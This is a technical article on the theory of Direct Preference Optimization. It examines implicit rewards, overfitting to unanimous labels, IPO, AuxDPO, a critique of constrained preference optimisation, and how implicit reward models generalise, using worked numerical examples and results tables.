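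A separate reward model's estimate for C would also be a guess, but the KL penalty would then limit the damage from a bad one. If the estimate put C two points above A and B, the tilted distribution at β = 1 would give C a probability of 0.28. The DPO loss has no such limit because it depends only on the policy's probabilities for the responses in the data.

Kim and colleagues show that a gradient step raises a response's probability if the response wins more often in the data than the policy's implicit rewards predict, and lowers it if the response wins less often. They find that the step doesn't change the probability of a response that never appears in the data. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) prove the same for high-reward responses missing from the data, and conclude that DPO can't raise the probability of a good response that nobody compared.

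"No change" is only approximately right, because probabilities have to sum to one. If training adjusts the three logits in the example directly, C's logit doesn't change, but its probability rises from 5% to 5.6% because the other two logits do. In a network, responses also share weights. When Kim and colleagues trained a language model for one step on a single comparison, most other responses barely moved in probability, but one that resembled the preferred response became noticeably likelier. With a whole dataset of comparisons, many of the preferred responses became less likely, an effect called likelihood displacement.

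Pan and colleagues also work out what DPO learns when the winners and losers in the data come from independent distributions, π_w and π_l. The best policy is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) [π_w(y|x)/π_l(y|x)]^(1/β)

so the implicit reward is log(π_w/π_l), up to a prompt-only shift. They present this as a result that doesn't need the Bradley–Terry model, but it is the same reward that Pukdee and colleagues derived from that model. If one response is twice as common among the winners as among the losers, and another is equally common in both, then at β = 0.1 training multiplies the odds of the first relative to the second by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If the losers come from the reference and β = 1, the formula reduces to π_w, so the policy simply imitates whoever wrote the winners. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, better winners consistently improved the trained model, while changing the quality of the losers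 made little difference.

### When every label agrees

Many datasets contain only one judgement for each pair of responses. If that judgement favours B over A, the observed frequency is 100%, even if many people would prefer A. The best-fitting reward gap is then infinite, as it is for any perfectly consistent choices, so the best-fitting policy never answers A. Azar, Rowland and colleagues pointed out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2023) that this happens at every β, so the KL penalty that DPO is supposed to contain has no effect on the optimum.

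A separate reward model has the same infinite optimum, but Azar and colleagues argue that reward models usually stop well short of it, so the KL penalty acts on moderate rewards. With DPO, the policy itself overfits. In the example, an implicit reward gap of 5 makes B 53 times as likely as A at β = 1, and about 2 × 10²¹ times as likely at β = 0.1.

Training doesn't necessarily make the preferred response more likely. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Fisch and colleagues (2024) in which implicit rewards tended to infinity and even preferred responses often ended up with almost no probability. This can happen because the loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards. A policy that answers B 0.1% of the time, A 0.001% of the time and C otherwise has an implicit reward gap of 5.6 between B and A at β = 1,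 and a loss of only 0.004.

Azar and colleagues' alternative is identity preference optimisation (IPO), the variant of DPO with a fixed target for each gap. If h is the difference between the two responses' log-ratios to the reference, the loss is

(h − 1/(2β))²

In IPO, the implicit reward gap is βh, so its target is 0.5 at every β. This finite target keeps the policy from drifting without limit, but it changes the implicit reward. If people prefer B with frequency p, the best-fitting gap is p − 0.5, which is 0.231 in the example, where the Bradley–Terry gap is 1. Hu and colleagues explain that IPO estimates a reward equal to the average probability that people prefer a response to a draw from the reference.

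### A policy that can't express the reward

Even with unlimited data on every pair of responses and choices that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, a network may be unable to represent the correct reward. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) describes the problem geometrically. If there are m possible prompt-response pairs, a reward function is a point in a space with m dimensions. A network with d adjustable weights can produce implicit rewards only on a surface of at most d dimensions, and for a language model d is far smaller than m.

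If the true reward lies on this surface after a suitable prompt-only shift, DPO finds it. Otherwise, DPO finds the closest fit on the surface. That fit depends on which comparisons the developer collected, as it also does when no Bradley–Terry model matches the preferences.

The example has three responses, D, E and F, with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third. The trained policy has one parameter, θ, and assigns them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It can make D more likely only by making E less likely relative to F. D's implicit reward exceeds F's by βθ and E's by 2βθ. The true differences are 1 and −1, so no value of θ fits both.

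The table shows results at β = 1 when nearly all comparisons involve one pair. The last row gives the best the same limited policy can do on the KL-regularised objective with the true reward.

| Training | θ | D | E | F | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the reference) | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 2.00 |
| DPO, mostly D against F | 1 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 1.85 |
| DPO, mostly D against E | −0.5 | 0.186 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 2.20 |
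| DPO, mostly E against F | −2 | 0.016 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 2.75 |
| KL-regularised optimum | −0.995 | 0.091 | 0.664 | 0.245 | 2.42 |

In the second row, DPO correctly learns that D is better than F, but makes the best response the least likely one. The average reward falls below the reference's. Exact KL-regularised training with an accurate reward can't cause this drop, because staying at the reference incurs no penalty and any move away must raise the average reward by at least as much as the penalty it adds. Missing coverage doesn't explain the drop either, since the reference gives every response a good chance. The policy in the fourth row has a higher average reward than the optimum, but at β = 1 its additional KL penalty outweighs the extra reward.

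The comparison is slightly unfair to DPO because it assumes the two-stage method has a perfect reward. A real reward model is also a network with limited weights, and one with a single adjustable parameter would make similar mistakes. But the reward model and the policy can have different limits. A reward model only has to score responses, so two-stage training can sometimes learn a reward that the policy could never express as a log-ratio.

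Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number δ to the implicit reward of each response in the training data. Without a constraint, these numbers could fit all the preferences by themselves and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore penalises any δ that would change the policy's best first step away from the reference. A δ avoids the penalty if δ(y) times the gradient of log π(y) averages to zero under the reference. In the example, this gradient is 1 for D, −1 for E and 0 for F, so D and E must have the same δ, while F's can take any value. The true rewards then fit exactly with θ = −0.5, whichever pair dominates the data, provided that the comparisons link all three responses.

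The average reward is then 2.20, still below the optimal 2.42, because AuxDPO's guarantee holds only for large β, where the policy stays close to the reference.

In the experiments, Llama 3.1 8B was trained on general preference data from UltraFeedback and tested on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Its accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When the training data came from MMLU-Pro itself, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. AuxDPO also ranked responses better than DPO in every test across three models, though IPO beat it in one test. These gains are substantial but don't prove the diagnosis, because an extra number for each response could also help by absorbing noisy labels that would otherwise distort the policy.

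### Must the optimum favour the preferred response?

Yang and colleagues (ICML 2026) make the broader claim that DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective if and only if the optimal policy π* gives every preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. They define δ as log(π(y_w)/π(y_l)), where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one, so the condition is that δ is positive for every pair when π = π*.

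The formula for the tilted distribution gives

δ* = δ_ref + [r(y_w) − r(y_l)]/β

This equation holds whether δ* is positive or negative, so DPO's derivation does not require π* to favour y_w. Rearranging the equation gives the reward gap, β(δ* − δ_ref), and substituting that gap into the Bradley–Terry model gives the preference probability that DPO fits.

The three-response example is a counterexample to the claim. People prefer B to A 73.1% of the time, but the reference policy makes A 2.8 times as likely as B, so δ_ref is −1.030. At β = 1 the reward gap adds 1, so δ* is −0.030. The optimal policy therefore still ranks A slightly above B, which violates Yang and colleagues' condition. Yet its implicit rewards give B a preference probability of σ(−0.030 + 1.030) = 73.1%, matching the data, so π* also minimises the DPO loss.

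The error seems to arise in a single step. Yang and colleagues first observe that if people prefer y_w, then δ* must be greater than δ_ref, which is true because the reward gap is positive. They then formalise this observation as δ* > 0, which is a much stronger statement. Their theorem also describes DPO as pushing δ above δ_ref, without specifying where δ stops. If the data follow the Bradley–Terry model, 26.9% of the labels in the example favour A, and the gradients from these labels cancel those from the other labels exactly at δ*.

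The paper is still right that a KL-regularised optimum can favour a response that people like less, and it describes this as a legitimate trade-off rather than a failure of RLHF. A developer who dislikes the trade-off needs a different target. But it would be strange to require a positive δ* for every pair. If the preferred answer is 50 tokens longer than the other, and each extra token lowers its log-probability by about one nat, δ_ref is around −50. At β = 0.1, the longer answer would need a reward advantage of more than 5 before the policy gave that exact string a higher probability than the shorter one.

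In the DPO gradient, each pair has the weight σ(−β(δ − δ_ref)). At the start of training, δ equals δ_ref and every pair has a weight of one half, which then shrinks as δ rises. Yang and colleagues say that the weight is small when δ_ref is very negative, but this isn't true at the start. By the time the pair with the long answer reached δ = 0, its weight would be only 0.007. A run can therefore end with a low loss even though the rejected response is still the likelier one in many pairs. Yang and colleagues call the region where δ lies between δ_ref and 0 the undesirable solution space. In the three-response example, π* itself lies in this region, so a method that always avoids the region can't always find the KL-regularised optimum.

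Their method, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), does change the target. It adds a reward for raising δ, which in the loss becomes a margin that the implicit gap has to exceed:

γ [1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x)]

With γ = 0.0055, the margin in the example is about 0.03, just enough to make A and B equally likely. The implicit gap rises from 1 to 1.03, so it no longer matches the true reward gap. For a 100-token response, 1/π_ref can easily be 10³⁰, so the formula is usable only with a very small γ or some rescaling.

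On Arena-Hard, a test of conversational ability, Llama 3 8B won 32.6% of comparisons after CPO and 28.9% after DPO, and the 90% confidence intervals don't overlap. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rates were 26.6% and 25.1%. So the new target may well be useful, but these results aren't evidence about whether the old one was equivalent to RLHF.

### Judging unfamiliar responses

With limited data, an implicit reward and an explicit one can fit the same comparisons but rank other responses differently. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained both kinds from the same language models on each of three preference datasets. They then measured how often each kind ranked the preferred response higher, first on new examples from the training dataset and then on five other datasets. The table averages their results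 over the three training sets.

| Model | Familiar data, implicit | Familiar data, explicit | Other datasets, implicit | Other datasets, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 73.4% | 74.5% | 60.3% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 78.8% | 77.8% | 66.1% | 67.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 77.8% | 77.6% | 64.1% | 67.3% |

The implicit and explicit rewards did about equally well on data like their training data. On other datasets, the explicit reward did better in over 90% of comparisons. Across all their tests of distribution shift, Lin and colleagues found that the implicit reward trailed by 3% on average and 7% at most. The exceptions included Gemma 2B, whose implicit reward did slightly better when trained on conversations from Chatbot Arena and tested on responses from UltraFeedback or Nectar, another chat dataset.

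A few percentage points of accuracy can matter when a model trains on its own judgements. Lin and colleagues ran two further rounds of DPO on Gemma 2B, using a reward model to pick the best and worst of eight new responses to each prompt. The length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward, but only to 11.1% with the implicit reward.

A policy can write good responses even if its implied reward is poor at ranking them. Rafailov and colleagues tested policies trained on Reddit summaries by having them summarise news articles. GPT-4 preferred the DPO policy's summaries to the reference summaries 36% of the time, compared with 26% for PPO.

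An implicit reward model can rank responses correctly without being able to generate correct ones reliably. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves that an implicit reward can score every correct response at least a margin M above every incorrect one while the total probability of correct responses rises by a factor of no more than e^(M/β). With M = 1 and β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. If the reference policy produces a correct answer once in a billion attempts, a trained policy whose implicit reward ranks every response correctly may still produce one only about once in 45,000. This result undermines one explanation for the gap, which is that an implicit reward should suffer when writing a correct proof is harder than checking one, because the model can raise the reward of a correct answer only by making that answer likelier.

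They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. A model with a billion parameters learned to tell valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy using its implicit reward, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward, even though it couldn't produce any valid routes itself.

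Razin and colleagues' explanation is that implicit rewards depend too much on the exact words. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response. Two answers with the same meaning tend to have similar representations, so training on one also tends to change the score of the other in the same direction. An implicit reward is computed from the probabilities of particular tokens. These sum to one at each position, so training that makes "Yes" more likely may make "Sure" less likely in the same place.

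The clearest case is a one-token response. Suppose a model is trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", and training changes only the last layer, which has separate weights for each token. The softmax's normalising constant cancels in the DPO loss, so the gradient affects only the weights for "Yes" and "No". The difference in implicit reward between "Sure" and "Nope" therefore stays at zero however long training lasts. Razin and colleagues prove that in this setting the implicit reward's accuracy on unseen tokens is exactly 50%, counting ties as half right. An explicit reward can rank unseen tokens correctly if their representations are similar enough to those of "Yes" and "No".

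The implicit reward can do worse than chance on longer responses. In one experiment, four small models learned to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. The explicit and implicit rewards both ranked the answers perfectly in their original wordings. On paraphrases, the explicit reward was still perfect, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time.

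This test was deliberately narrow, with four wordings of each answer. In broader tests, with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the explicit reward was again usually better when the responses were paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish. But when models trained on general chat judged mathematics or code, the implicit reward did as well or better. That fits the explanation, because the wording of the training answers doesn't help either kind of reward much in a new field. The result also suggests that the kind of shift matters more than its size.

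All of these tests measure how often a reward ranks two responses correctly, and they reveal little about the sizes of the gaps.

### Rewards for single tokens

A response's probability is a product over tokens, so its implicit reward is a sum over tokens:

β log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = Σₜ β log [π(yₜ|sₜ)/π_ref(yₜ|sₜ)]

where sₜ is the prompt and the text before token t. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q\**, interpret the terms of this sum. For the optimal policy, each one is the change in soft value that the token brings about, V(sₜ, yₜ) − V(sₜ). A model trained only on whole responses can therefore give credit to individual tokens.

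In the earlier maths problem, where β = 0.1 and the reference succeeds 10% of the time, starting with "Let" raises the soft value and earns 0.14, while starting with "The" earns −0.14. The rest of a correct answer earns 0.09 after "Let" and 0.37 after "The", so the total is 0.23 either way. This is potential shaping with the soft value as the potential. The token rewards reflect how the reference's chance of success changes as the answer is written, so "Let" can earn a positive reward even if nobody has a preference about the word itself.

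Some methods use these numbers as process rewards, which score the steps of a solution as well as its final answer. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains an implicit reward on whole solutions and derives step scores from it, so people don't have to label every step. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses such scores in reinforcement learning. But interpreting the numbers as process rewards assumes that the trained model is close to the optimum for the outcome reward, and that its training data contain enough information about the alternatives at each step. If every compared solution to a problem starts with "Let", that token's term cancels from the DPO loss, so the loss doesn't constrain its reward.

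Even an exact soft value is an optimistic measure of progress when β is small. At β = 0.05, a prefix from which the reference succeeds 1% of the time has a soft value of 0.77, compared with 1 for certain success. A step that cuts the reference's chance of success from 100% to 1% would therefore lower the soft value by only 0.23.

Training on right-or-wrong labels instead of comparisons adds another difficulty, because the absolute level of the implicit reward then matters. Suppose σ(r) is meant to be the probability that a solution is correct. Since an implicit reward always has Z = 1, the average reward of the reference's correct solutions can't exceed β log(1/p), where p is the reference's success rate. For an easy problem with p = 0.9 and β = 0.05, this limit is about 0.005, so σ(r) for a typical correct solution can't be higher than about 50.1%. Incorrect solutions can still have very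 negative rewards, so the model may rank solutions well even though its probabilities are badly wrong.
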